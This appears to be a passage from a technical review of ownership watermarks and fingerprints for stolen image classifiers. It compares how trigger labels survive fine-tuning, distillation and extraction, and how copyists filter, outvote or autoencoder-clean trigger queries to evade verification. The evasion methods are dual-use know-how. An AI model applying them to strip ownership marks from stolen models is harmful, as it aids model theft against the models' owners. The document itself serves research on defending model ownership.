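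Pautov and colleagues treat each noisy copy as an independent trial. If 64 out of 64 agree, their formula puts the probability that another noisy copy agrees at 0.94 or more, with 95 per cent confidence for each image. But they need this to hold for 100 images at once, which their lemma guarantees only with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. Raising the confidence per image to 99.95 per cent would bring the joint figure to 95 per cent and lower the bound only to 0.88. Even then, the calculation ignores that an owner who tries thousands of blends will accept some with unreliable labels that passed all 64 checks by luck.

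The guarantee also covers only copies made with the same kind of noise. Pautov and colleagues limited the length of this noise to 40, but the distilled networks' weights were 45 to 55 away from the original's on CIFAR-10 and about 82 away on CIFAR-100.

The trigger labels still survived distillation well, which weakens most fingerprints. On CIFAR-10, distilled copies reproduced 74 to 85 per cent of them, depending on what the copyist could see and train on. But independent models trained on CIFAR-10 also matched 53 to 58 per cent. If the chance rate is 58 per cent, the binomial formula requires at least 77 matches out of 100 to keep false accusations below 1 in 10,000. A copyist who trained only on the owner's labels, without the probabilities, would usually escape detection, because those copies matched 73.7 per cent on average. Networks trained on a different dataset matched only about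 13 per cent, so the independent models' matches come mostly from learning the same task from the same data.

Pautov and colleagues suggest correcting this by rejecting any image that a set of independent models gives the same label, but they report their results without this rule. AnaFP and IrisFP already use independent models in this way.

### Random noise or simulated fine-tuning

The noise test and Li and Wang's alternating loop both try to predict what a copyist will do to the network, but they differ mainly in the direction they move the weights. Fine-tuning moves them in directions that affect the network's answers on normal pictures, while noise moves them in all directions at once. In a network with millions of weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular gradient. To first order, random noise of length 40 in a network with 21 million weights, about the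 size of a ResNet-34, typically shifts a score as much as a step of length 0.009 along that score's own gradient. A label can therefore pass 64 noise tests and still be weak in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights.

The noise in these experiments was probably too strong for first-order reasoning alone to describe. Pautov and colleagues found that labels transferred best when they put no limit on how much accuracy the noisy copies lost. Having no limit makes the test harsher, but some of the copies may then be worse classifiers than any copyist would deploy.

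Li and Wang's loop moves the weights in a more realistic direction, but each round tests the trigger on only one mildly fine-tuned copy, and the owner must first train the network on the new trigger. Fingerprinting leaves the network unchanged, so an owner can make a few altered copies once and test thousands of candidates on them. AnaFP's six copies include distilled networks, which neither the noise nor the loop imitates. AnaFP's performance levelled off at about six networks in each set, and using only fine-tuned copies and independent models of a single architecture lowered the AUC from 0.957 to 0.912.

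An owner with enough computing power would do best to combine these ideas by fine-tuning real copies of the model at several learning rates and keeping the inputs that retain their labels in every copy. Post-triggers could go through the same check after the loop finishes.

### What persistence means without a planted mark

Fine-tuning removes the updates that maintained a trigger's label, whereas a fingerprint's labels are a by-product of ordinary training, so there are no planted labels to undo. If the copyist fine-tunes at a low learning rate on data similar to the training set, the network already makes few errors on it, and by the first-order formula its scores hardly change.

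Nothing in ordinary training keeps the boundary near a fingerprint input in place. A high learning rate can move it, and distillation trains a new network whose boundary matches the old one mainly where the copyist has data. Fingerprinting depends on accidental differences between networks, and some of these disappear when a copyist trains a new one. The two-weight classifier is the extreme case, because every version trained only on normal data ends up with nearly the same boundary, which leaves no fingerprint to extract.

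The owner of a fingerprint also has fewer ways to improve it than the owner of a watermark, who can strengthen the weights around the triggers, as Gan and colleagues do, or teach the network more triggers. A fingerprint's owner can only search for better inputs. However, fingerprinting doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, and it can protect a network that the owner is unable to retrain, including one already in customers' hands. The owner should still register the inputs in advance, as with triggers.

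The limits in AnaFP are also useful for triggers that the owner trains into the network. The owner could measure how far fine-tuning shifts the scores on each post-trigger and require a margin more than twice as large. The owner could also use a few independent models to set the upper limit, which Li and Wang's loss lacks.

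## Whether a lasting label makes a trigger look normal

The limits in AnaFP govern how long a trigger's label lasts and how many independent networks share it. Li and Wang write that searching for images whose labels survive fine-tuning produces post-triggers "indistinguishable from normal images from the DNN's perspective" (DNN stands for deep neural network). If they are right, a single search gives the owner labels that last and queries that a copyist can't pick out.

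### Normal to a person, to the classifier or to a detector

A trigger can look normal in three senses. It can look normal to a person, by showing something the service is likely to receive, such as a lorry for a service that sorts vehicles. It can look normal within the marked classifier, if its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) fall among those of normal images. It can also pass a separate detector that the copyist might run, trained on normal images to flag anything unlike them. This detector can use another network's features, so its result may differ from a check of the classifier's activations.

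Li and Wang's phrase concerns the classifier, and it must refer to the activations as well as the output, because a network returns a label for any picture, including plain noise. Their method keeps each post-trigger close to its plain trigger but doesn't try to make it look normal to a person. By the earlier bound, the change averages at most about 0.07 per pixel value for λ₁ = 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a noise trigger still looks like noise afterwards.

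The complicated distribution of post-triggers may make them hard to forge, but it doesn't hide them from a detector trained on normal images. Such a detector can flag an image that is far from the normal ones without modelling the triggers.

A marked network can sharply separate triggers from pictures that a person might not tell apart from them. *ComMark* (2025) uses photographs with a particular JPEG compression as triggers, which should look ordinary to most people. The marked network returned the secret label for over 99 per cent of them, but for at most 18.99 per cent of images with other kinds of distortion.

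### From a lasting label to resemblance

Li and Wang state their argument in one sentence. Spelled out, it seems to need four steps:

1. The post-trigger keeps its label when the network trains on normal images.
2. Its gradients therefore agree with those of normal images.
3. The network therefore recognises it by the same features.
4. The post-trigger therefore resembles normal images.

The two-weight classifier is an example of how step 2 can go wrong. Its two inputs can represent the activations entering the last layer of a larger network, with all normal images on the first axis. The table gives the cosine of the angle between each trigger and a normal "plus" image. A positive value means their gradients agree.

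| Trigger | Cosine with a normal "plus" image | Distance from the normal axis | Keeps its label after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Isolated: (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Opposed: (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.8 | No |
| Opposed, with a larger margin: (−0.6, 2.4) | −0.24 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Result of Li and Wang's loop: (−0.16, 1.00) | −0.16 | 1.0 | Yes |

Four of the five triggers keep their labels, but only one of those four agrees with normal images. The others rely on isolation or a large margin, and the loop's result is close to isolation because it is almost at a right angle to the normal data. A real network has many more directions, and normal images use a lot of them, so real post-triggers may behave differently. But in general, a lasting label doesn't show that a trigger agrees with normal images.

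Step 3 is also doubtful. In a fully connected layer, the overlap between two images' gradients is the similarity between the activations entering the layer multiplied by the similarity between the signals flowing back to it from the class scores. The total overlap is the sum of these products over all layers. Two images' gradients can therefore overlap strongly because of one or two layers, even if their activations differ in the others.

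Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, prove that similar activations imply overlapping gradients in networks made of fully connected layers. They define "representation entanglement" as the lowest absolute cosine similarity, at any layer, between the activations of triggers and normal images, and show that it is a lower limit on the gradient overlap. Li and Wang need the converse, that overlapping gradients imply similar activations.

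Because entanglement ignores the sign, the agreeing and opposed triggers in the table both have a value of 0.6, although fine-tuning strengthens the agreeing trigger's label and erases the opposed trigger's. This may explain why Xiao and colleagues link greater overlap to greater resistance to removal, while the analysis by Doan and colleagues links it to more forgetting. Each can be right for a different set of triggers.

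If a watermark really depended on the features that the network uses for its normal task, removing it should cost accuracy. Xiao and colleagues tested this with an attack on watermarks that had survived earlier removal methods. The copyist has 5 per cent of the normal data for CIFAR-10 and does the following:

- adds strong adversarial disturbances to some of these pictures and gives them random labels;
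- resets the network's last layer;
- fine-tunes on the altered and unaltered pictures together, with a penalty that pushes the last layer away from its old weights.

One highly entangled watermark kept its label through ordinary fine-tuning, but the attack reduced its recall by 91.25 per cent while lowering accuracy on normal images by only 0.54 per cent.

Their own watermark is a counterexample to step 4. They collect varied pictures from outside the classifier's subject, put them all in one invented class, and train the network so that the pictures' activations overlap with those of normal images. These triggers kept at least 70.15 per cent of their labels in extracted copies, even after the attack above. The activations overlap because of this training, even though the pictures show unrelated things.

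Classifiers also use patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They changed each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly until a classifier assigned it a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. Most of the resulting photographs look mislabelled to a person. Yet a new classifier trained only on them labelled about 63 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, so the faint changes carried information about the classes. A post-trigger could contain the same sort of pattern, which would let the network classify it as a cat even though a person sees only noise.

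Replies published later that year qualified the result. Gabriel Goh found that some, but not all, of the information came from robust patterns, the kind that survive small changes to the pixels. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful about the real classes. So some of these patterns are shared between networks, while others are specific to one. An owner should prefer the specific ones, because independent models are likely to respond to the shared ones too and cause false matches.

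The argument has a simpler gap when the owner has no training photographs. The simulated fine-tuning then uses stand-in images that show nothing people can recognise. Even if all four steps held, the post-triggers would resemble those images, and a detector trained on real photographs could still flag them as abnormal.

### Triggers made from training photographs

The reverse claim, that building triggers from normal images helps their labels last, is more convincing. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds such triggers in two ways. One places two training photographs, say an aeroplane and a cat, in opposite corners of a larger white canvas. The other blends two photographs pixel by pixel. In both cases the owner labels the result as a third class.

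They argue that fine-tuning mostly discards information that the normal task doesn't need, such as the word "TEST" on a photograph. The classifier does need the features of aeroplanes and cats, so a copyist can't train those away without damaging it. To make the watermark harder to remove, they randomly mask weights during training, which spreads it over more of the network. They also add fine-tuning steps at a low learning rate so that the network adapts to them.

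On CIFAR-10, both versions kept all their labels through ten rounds of fine-tuning, while the methods of Zhang and colleagues and Adi and colleagues kept 89 and 84 per cent. After transfer to ten classes from CIFAR-100, the new triggers kept about 78 to 79 per cent, compared with 70 and 41 per cent for the other two methods. The tests were fairly gentle, though, because fine-tuning used only 1,000 to 2,000 images. Part of the gain also came from the extra training steps, which raised recall after fine-tuning by an average of 10 points across four datasets and by more than 20 points on CIFAR-100.

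These results support the idea that shared features help labels last, but they also show that a lasting label is weak evidence that a trigger looks normal. The version with white corners lasted as well as the blended one, although Wen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could easily spot the corners. The strength of the blend also made little difference, since the marked networks learned every trigger and had nearly the same accuracy at 50, 70 or 90 per cent of one photograph.

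The same comparison includes some of the best evidence for agreement, from an older method called entangled watermarking, which trains a network to give triggers and normal images similar activations. Its recall rose from 87.41 per cent to 95.98 per cent during fine-tuning on normal images. Isolation or a large margin can't explain an increase, so normal training must have reinforced the secret labels. This method's triggers are not drawn from the training data, so agreement inside the network again didn't require them to look normal.

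### Whether triggers separate from normal images in the activations

A trigger can't look to the classifier exactly like a normal image of the class that a person would give it. The final layer computes the scores only from the previous layer's activations, so two images with identical activations there get the same label. For the classifier to give a car the owner's secret label "airplane", the car's activations near the output must resemble those of aeroplanes or occupy a region of their own. A trigger therefore looks normal to the classifier only if its activations resemble those of normal images from the secret class.

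Research on backdoors has mostly found that inputs with a trigger occupy their own regions of a network's activation space. Many defences rely on this, according to *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech models. Images or recordings with a planted trigger get the same label as real members of the class, but the network reaches that label through different activations. A method called activation clustering splits the activations of all training examples with one label into two groups. If one group consists mainly of triggers, the method has found the backdoor. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports this separation for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a trigger pattern blended into photographs. The activations of altered and normal images form two clusters in one of the models trained to isolate the backdoor.

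According to a survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), triggers that differ from image to image, or that spread their influence over many neurons, can avoid forming a clear cluster. Attackers can also design triggers to imitate the activation statistics of normal images. Post-triggers differ from image to image because the optimiser adjusts each one separately, and with random labels, 50 triggers leave only about five per class to form a cluster. But a copyist can still look for triggers by measuring how far each query's activations lie from those of normal images with the same label.

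Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, compare several kinds of trigger more directly. They shrink four photographs from different classes, for example an aeroplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, and join them into one image with a label such as "frog". They choose the source classes that best cover the range of the normal data, and the label to which an unmarked network gives the lowest probability for these images. During marking, an extra loss pulls the network's outputs for the triggers towards those for real frogs and pushes them away from those for other classes.

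Activation maps show that the abstract pictures Adi and colleagues use as triggers activate different neurons from normal images, while the four-photograph triggers activate nearly the same ones. In an unmarked network, the outputs for the four-photograph triggers lie between those for the four source classes, and marking moves them towards the target class. Centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure, also rises between the triggers and every normal class. Some of this is a direct result of training with the extra loss, and the plots show only two dimensions of the data. Still, the closer coupling with normal images seems to help the labels last. In a CIFAR-10 test, copies made by extraction kept 82.30 per cent of the labels without the extra loss and 94.61 per cent with it.

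So triggers can have activations much like those of normal images. *DeepTracer* achieves this by building triggers from photographs of the normal classes and training for the similarity, and Li and Wang's search does neither. A grid of four small photographs still looks odd to a person, so these triggers resemble normal images only in their activations, though standard outlier detectors also missed most of them.

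A trigger can also look normal in one network and abnormal in another. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) measures this with entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability out. In the backdoors it examines, which use natural features and leave the images' labels correct, the triggers' entropy overlaps with that of normal images in a weak model but tends to deviate in the model under suspicion. A trigger that looks normal in other networks may therefore be detectable in the watermarked network, which has learned it.

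Li and Wang could check their claim with a similar comparison, but they haven't published one. At each layer, they would measure the distance from every post-trigger to normal images with the same label, then do the same for plain triggers and held-out photographs. If the optimisation works as they claim, post-triggers should be about as far from the normal images as the photographs are.

### Starting from a realistic picture

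Zhu and colleagues work in the opposite order, first making pictures that look normal to a person and then finding a way to make them identify the network. They also object to any use of secret wrong labels, because a network that memorises them learns shortcuts from superficial patterns to labels, which an attacker can use to fool the network without knowing the triggers.

They tested this on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. One attack searches for a single change of up to 200 pixels, less than half a per cent of the picture, that makes the network misclassify as many photographs as possible. A second attack changes up to 50 pixels and can change different ones in each photograph. The table gives the percentage of photographs on which each attack succeeded.

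| Network | Accuracy on normal images | Same change for all photographs | Separate change for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.3 | 2.4 | 32.4 |
| Entangled watermarking | 95.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Random smoothing | 97.2 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Margin-based | 89.8 | 12.3 | 38.9 |
| MEA-Defender (blends of two classes) | 87.9 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 98.0 | 2.5 | 21.2 |

Most of the damage doesn't show up in accuracy on normal images. The network with random smoothing is only about a point less accurate than the unmarked one, but the single fixed change fools it about 30 times as often as it fools the unmarked one. The margin-based scheme looks much safer, partly because it trains on adversarial versions of its triggers. When Zhu and colleagues also gave an unmarked network adversarial training, the marked one was still easier to fool. They then found a pattern that, when subtracted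 from this scheme's mislabelled triggers, makes the network classify them correctly. Adding this pattern to new photographs fooled the network far more often than adding random noise did.

These shortcuts are another sign that a marked network handles triggers differently from normal images. Post-triggers could have the same problem because their labels are also arbitrary. Optimising them might reduce it by leaving the network less to memorise, but nobody has run these attacks on a network marked with post-triggers.

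Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their triggers correct labels. They generate the pictures with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture of the requested class appears. They steer this process towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong, in up to three stages:

1. They adjust the starting noise, which alters large features of the finished picture such as its shape and composition.
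2. They nudge the picture towards misclassification after each denoising step.
3. They refine the finished picture with further small changes, each followed by more denoising to keep it realistic.

The first stage would normally require the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes too much computation. The method instead treats the effect of the chain as a constant and uses only the classifier's gradient at the finished picture. The result might be a picture of a recognisable church that ordinary classifiers label as something else. The owner then trains the network to label it "church".

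Training on normal images should support such a label because the label is correct, as in the agreeing case of the two-weight example. The scores below are corrected for false matches as described earlier, but those for the rival methods are not.

| Trigger labels kept (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 87.4 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Best rival | 81.4 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
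| After extraction | 88.0 | 83.0 | 68.0 |
| Best rival | 87.8 | 71.8 | 49.3 |

The gains after extraction come from the training method as well as the pictures. The owner softens the network's output probabilities and encourages similar answers when a patch of the picture is missing, both of which make the network easier to imitate. The owner also hardens the weights, much as Gan and colleagues do. The labels are less secure if the copyist fine-tunes on adversarial examples. Only 55.7 per cent survived this, compared with 25 and 32 per cent for two rival methods.

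Zhu and colleagues also explain why some rival methods did so well after extraction. They relabelled unaltered photographs of one class as another and trained a network on them often. These labels transferred to extracted copies better than those of any established method, but the network had learned to misclassify much of the surrounding class, and in the extreme case all of it. With 100 classes, this lowers overall accuracy by only about 1 point, so it is easy to miss. Something similar happens with MEA-Defender. Its recall after extraction fell from 87.8 to 30.4 per cent when Zhu and colleagues removed from the copyist's queries the training pictures that the marked CIFAR-10 network misclassified.

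A trigger can look normal to a person and keep its label only because the owner has damaged the classifier around it. Realistic pictures with correct labels avoid this damage, and they also kept most of their labels when an anomaly detector screened the inputs. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the activations of these pictures with those of normal images, but the attack results suggest that the network doesn't need to process these pictures differently.

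The owner in Li and Wang's setting can't use the method as it stands, because it requires the full training set, which this owner doesn't have, and a diffusion model that can generate the classifier's classes. Public generators cover everyday objects, but probably not the categories of a specialised medical or industrial classifier. Where a suitable generator exists, the owner could use it to make the difficult pictures and use stand-in images to preserve the network's normal behaviour, but nobody has tested this combination.

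## Filtering out trigger queries, and triggers built to pass

Zhu and colleagues' realistic trigger images kept most of their labels when an anomaly detector screened the queries, but someone who copies a model can use several other kinds of filter.

### Outvoting the watermark

Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, consider an attacker who has stolen several networks for the same task from different companies. The attacker runs a service that sends each query to all of them and returns the most common answer, picking at random if there is no winner. Ordinary pictures get the right label because all the networks are accurate. A trigger gets its secret label from only one network, since the others never learned it.

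Seven networks were trained on handwritten digits, each with its own ten abstract pictures as triggers, and every network learned all of its triggers. The owners recovered about a quarter of their trigger labels on average when all seven networks voted on the answer, and 34 per cent when three voted. If the other networks answered unfamiliar pictures at random, the figures would be 32 and 43 per cent. The measured figures are probably lower because similar networks tend to agree about an unfamiliar picture, although ten triggers per network is a small sample.

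Hitaj and Mancini conclude that such an owner can't prove anything, but this depends on the number of triggers. With ten classes and 50 triggers, the owner needs 15 matches to keep the risk of a false accusation below 1 in 10,000. A match rate of 34 per cent gives 17, which is enough, but a vote of seven networks leaves about 13, which is usually too few. With a thousand classes, three matches out of 50 are enough, and they expect each owner to recover about one label in seven, which gives about seven matches. Voting therefore works best for tasks with few classes, and the copyist has to steal several good networks to do it.

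### A detector made from the stolen network

Their second attack needs only one stolen network. The attacker removes its output layer, feeds the network ordinary photographs and likely triggers, and trains a small three-layer classifier on the activations to tell the two apart. Each pass over the data took less than two seconds on a laptop. When the classifier flags a query, the attacker's service returns a random class, because a refusal might make the owner suspicious.

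Hitaj and Mancini built detectors from five standard ImageNet networks, which told photographs from abstract pictures with 93 to 96 per cent accuracy. Abstract pictures are easy to detect, and the copyist had similar ones to train on. The accuracy figures also combine missed triggers with false alarms. If a detector with 95 per cent accuracy errs equally often on both kinds of image, one in twenty queries from honest customers gets a random answer.

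Even a good detector can leave enough evidence to verify ownership when there are many classes. Suppose it catches 93 per cent of 50 triggers. With ten classes, about eight still match, including chance matches from random answers, and verification fails. With a thousand classes, three or four match, which is around the threshold.

### Rebuilding the picture

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from it. If it is trained only on ordinary photographs, it learns to rebuild those well and tends to lose anything unusual, such as added text or noise. Someone who has stolen a network can use an autoencoder to clean a trigger before passing it to the network.

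Cleaning every query makes the service noticeably less accurate, so Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, clean only suspicious ones. They apply two tests to each picture *x*, whose rebuilt version is AE(*x*):

- The reconstruction error, $\|x - \text{AE}(x)\|_2^2$, is large if the autoencoder changed the picture a lot.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is large if the network's output changes after cleaning.

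The service cleans any query that fails either test and leaves the rest unchanged. The copyist sets each threshold so that 5 per cent of ordinary pictures exceed it, which means the two tests together flag between 5 and 10 per cent of honest queries. Cleaning these queries does less damage than answering them at random, because the network often still recognises a cleaned photograph.

Namba and Sakuma tried nine kinds of trigger on each of four datasets, and the table shows five of them on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the labels that remain after cleaning every trigger, and after pruning the network and then fine-tuning it.

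| Trigger | Flagged (%) | Labels left after cleaning (%) | Labels left after pruning and fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with "TEST" in grey | 98 | 7 | 57 |
| Photographs with added noise | 100 | 1 | 7 |
| Pure random noise | 100 | 23 | 30 |
| Adversarial examples with correct labels | 100 | 73 | 86 |
| Handwritten "1" | 27 | 100 | 1 |

To a person, the handwritten digits look the least like CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the filter missed most of them, and cleaning never changed their labels. On CIFAR-100 the filter flagged under 4 per cent of these digits. It probably missed them because a plain shape on a flat background is easy to reconstruct, whatever the autoencoder was trained on. An image with an out-of-distribution subject can therefore pass a filter that measures only reconstruction error. A detector trained on examples of digits would catch them easily.

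Cleaning also worked much better on colour photographs than on simple images. On MNIST, 99 per cent of triggers marked "TEST" and all digits with added noise kept their labels, but only 40 per cent of pure noise images did. No kind of trigger kept a high share of its labels under both attacks on all four datasets.

### Hiding among ordinary photographs

Namba and Sakuma respond by using unaltered training photographs as triggers and giving them wrong labels. They argue that the copyist sees only the pictures, which are ordinary, and not the owner's labels. To make the labels last, they train the network so that only weights with large absolute values affect its answers.

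*How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses an encoder network that takes a photograph and the owner's logo and produces a picture nearly identical to the photograph. The encoder is trained to keep the pixels close to the original, preserve the picture's structure, fool a second network that classifies pictures as altered or original, and make the secret label easy to learn. Each picture gets its own random label. Unmarked networks matched 9 to 13 per cent of these labels, about the rate expected by chance.

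They then gave a copyist a tenth of the training data and examples of the triggers. A detector's AUC here is the probability that it ranks a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary picture. The AUC was 0.5 for a simple network and 0.65 for one built on ResNet-18 features. On older kinds of trigger, the AUCs were above 0.94 and about 0.98.

Both papers ignore the network's output when they argue that the triggers are concealed. The copyist runs the stolen network, so they can see the label it returns for each query and check whether that label fits the picture.

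### Eleven schemes against one filter

Lee and colleagues built a filter that makes this check. They trained a separate autoencoder for each class, using half of the test set. The marked network classifies each query, and the autoencoder for that class rebuilds it. The filter flags the query if any of three measures of the difference between it and the rebuilt version is too large. If a photograph of a ship has the secret label "cat", the cat autoencoder will probably rebuild it badly.

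They set the thresholds so that at most 0.1 per cent of the autoencoders' training pictures would fail, and tested the filter on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary pictures, so guessing scores 50 per cent. For 38 of the 55 marked models, the copyist could tell triggers from ordinary pictures with at least 85 per cent accuracy. The table gives the number of these models for each scheme, and the lowest and highest share of trigger labels kept across datasets after ordinary fine-tuning.

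| Trigger | Models with at least 85% detection (out of 5) | Labels left after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered training photographs | 1 | 0–6 |
| Photographs altered by an encoder | 4 | 4–20 |
| Photographs with text | 4 | 0–57 |
| Photographs with the owner's signature | 4 | 2–40 |
| Photographs with noise | 5 | 0–99 |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 13–79 |
| Random noise images | 5 | 0–11 |
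| Abstract pictures | 2 | 26–100 |
| Abstract pictures, "passport" scheme | 2 | 3–74 |
| Unrelated pictures | 3 | 93–100 |
| Entangled watermarking | 3 | 3–100 |

Namba and Sakuma's triggers, which are unaltered training photographs, were the hardest for the filter to detect. Its accuracy was between 55.5 and 82 per cent on four datasets and 85.5 per cent on the fifth, which contains traffic signs. This is still better than guessing, which fits the idea that mismatched labels make some of the triggers detectable. The encoder triggers of Li, Hu and colleagues were much easier to detect than in the original tests, with the filter reaching accuracies from 79 to 95 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the naive detector used in those tests.

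The best-hidden scheme was also the easiest to remove. After ten passes of fine-tuning, it kept at most 6 per cent of its labels on any dataset, and exponential weighting made no visible difference. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled photographs of the same kind pulled the secret labels back to the correct ones, as the first-order formula predicts. The encoder triggers probably faded for the same reason, keeping between 4 and 20 per cent of their labels here. Li, Hu and colleagues had measured a loss of at most 9.5 points after 100 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

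Unrelated pictures, by contrast, kept their labels through ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset but passed the filter on only two. After adversarial tuning, they kept between 0 and 33 per cent of their labels on four datasets. They kept nearly all of them on the traffic signs, until Lee and colleagues left out the extra pictures that the watermarked model had labelled.

Lee and colleagues also measured how large a disturbance is needed to change the label of each CIFAR-10 trigger. Unrelated pictures and noisy photographs needed a larger one than the triggers of two schemes that lost their labels easily, which is consistent with the role of the margin. They recommend giving all triggers one label and drawing them from the training distribution. Only the filter test supports the second recommendation, and following it gives the worst fine-tuning result in the table. None of the 11 schemes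 combines the two recommendations, so these experiments can't show whether a shared label would make up for the loss.

An accuracy of 85 per cent is also less damaging than it sounds. If the filter never flags an ordinary picture, it catches only 70 per cent of triggers at that accuracy. With 50 triggers and ten classes, 15 triggers get through and three or four of the blocked ones match by luck, which is enough for the owner if the network has kept all the trigger labels. The filter needs about 90 per cent accuracy before the expected number of matches drops below 15.

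The filter can wrongly flag far more than the target of 0.1 per cent of honest customers' pictures. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, its accuracy was 39.4 per cent when the triggers were unrelated pictures. That is worse than guessing, and it means the filter flagged at least 21 per cent of ordinary pictures. Each autoencoder was trained on only 25 images, so many photographs of the right class were unlike any it had been trained on.

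### The data a filter needs

*WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a filter depends on the copyist's data. It studied federated learning, in which many participants (clients) train a shared network on their own data and send back only the updated weights. Each client has a copy of the network, and some may misuse it. The owner's triggers are noise images with a coloured pattern for each class.

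In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 clients, each client had 500 images. A dishonest client trained a detector to separate its images from unrelated photographs. Each client had a balanced sample of all ten classes in one version of the experiment and only two classes in the other.

| Dishonest clients sharing data | Balanced data: triggers caught (%) | Balanced data: false alarms (%) | Two classes each: triggers caught (%) | Two classes each: false alarms (%) |
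|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 0.8 | 89.5 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 94.7 | 2.5 | 90.8 | 19.7 |
| 50 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 84.0 | 4.8 |

With unbalanced data, a single client's filter would spoil the answers to half of all ordinary queries, because pictures from the other eight classes differ from the client's data as much as the triggers do. With balanced data, ten clients together could run an effective filter, but a single client couldn't quite do so, because about 42 of the 100 triggers would still match. An owner needs 24 matches to keep the risk of a false accusation below 1 in 10,000. Tekgul and colleagues require 47 because they want a far smaller risk.

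They conclude that filtering isn't a practical worry in federated learning. An ordinary copyist is better placed to filter, because this kind of filter needs pictures but not labels, and customers steadily send the service relevant ones. The filter may therefore be weak when the service opens and improve with use, so owners have reason to test a suspect service early.

### Stamps that pass through an autoencoder

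In 2021, a year before the post-trigger paper, Li and Wang, in *Persistent Watermark for Image Classification Neural Networks by Penetrating the Autoencoder*, adapted triggers to a copyist who cleans every query. The owner can't see the copyist's autoencoder, but can train others like it, called shadow autoencoders. The method has four steps:

1. The owner turns a secret key into a few patterns and gives each one a label.
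2. The owner trains *K* shadow autoencoders on the training images, with a small penalty on the size of the compressed code.
3. For each pattern *P*, the key selects *J* training images $x_1, \dots, x_J$ to carry it. The owner then adjusts a stamp *T*, using gradients through the shadow autoencoders, to minimise the loss below.
4. The owner adds the finished stamp to its carrier images, gives them the secret label, and trains the classifier on them together with the remaining images.

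$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \frac{1}{JK}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\text{AE}_k(x_j + T) - T\big\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\,\|T - P\|_2^2$$

The first term is small if the stamp is still there after any of the shadow autoencoders rebuilds a stamped image. The second keeps the stamp close to the owner's pattern, which ties the stamp to the key. The post-trigger loss uses the same approach, but simulates fine-tuning instead of a filter.

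For example, suppose each picture is three numbers, normal pictures use only the first, and the autoencoder keeps the first two and sets the third to zero. The owner's pattern is (0, 0.6, 0.8). With λ₂ = 0.02, the value Li and Wang use, the best stamp is (0, 0.6, 0.016), so the optimiser has removed almost all of the part that the autoencoder would delete.

| | Original pattern | Optimised stamp |
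|---|---|---|
| Stamp before the filter | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.016) |
| Stamp after the filter | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| Reconstruction error | 0.64 | 0.0002 |
| Share of the stamp's score that survives | 36% | 99.9% |

Both stamps look the same after the filter, but the classifier learned to rely on different numbers in each. The last row assumes that it weighted each number in proportion to its size in the stamp, as gradient training from zero does. Most of the original pattern's score came from the third number, which the filter deletes, while the classifier had to learn the optimised stamp's label from the second number, which survives. The low reconstruction error suggests that such stamps might also pass a filter that flags suspicious queries before cleaning them, but Li and Wang didn't test one.

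The loss compares the output with the stamp alone, although a good autoencoder should return the carrier image too. In the example this doesn't matter, because the carrier adds a constant that doesn't depend on the stamp. In a real autoencoder the carrier's effect can depend on the stamp, so the loss as printed can reward a stamp that makes the carrier disappear.

Li and Wang tested this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes in ten classes. They used two patterns with 30 carrier images each, so 60 of the 60,000 training images became triggers. They trained the shadow autoencoders on 40,000 images and the copyist's on the other 20,000. The table gives the percentage of triggers that received their secret label with eight shadow autoencoders.

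| Trigger | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filtered | Fashion-MNIST, no filter | Fashion-MNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 98 | 21 | 100 | 19 |
| Ordinary stamp | 98 | 13 | 98 | 15 |
| Images from outside the training set | 100 | 12 | 100 | 11 |
| Wonder Filter | 100 | 11 | 100 | 11 |
| Optimised stamp | 100 | 94 | 100 | 89 |

Accuracy on the four ordinary kinds of trigger fell almost to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, while the optimised stamps kept almost all their labels behind an autoencoder that the owner had never seen. Accuracy on the stamps depended heavily on the number of shadow autoencoders. With two, it was 47 per cent on MNIST and 37 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. With four, it was 93 and 80 per cent, and beyond that it rose slowly.

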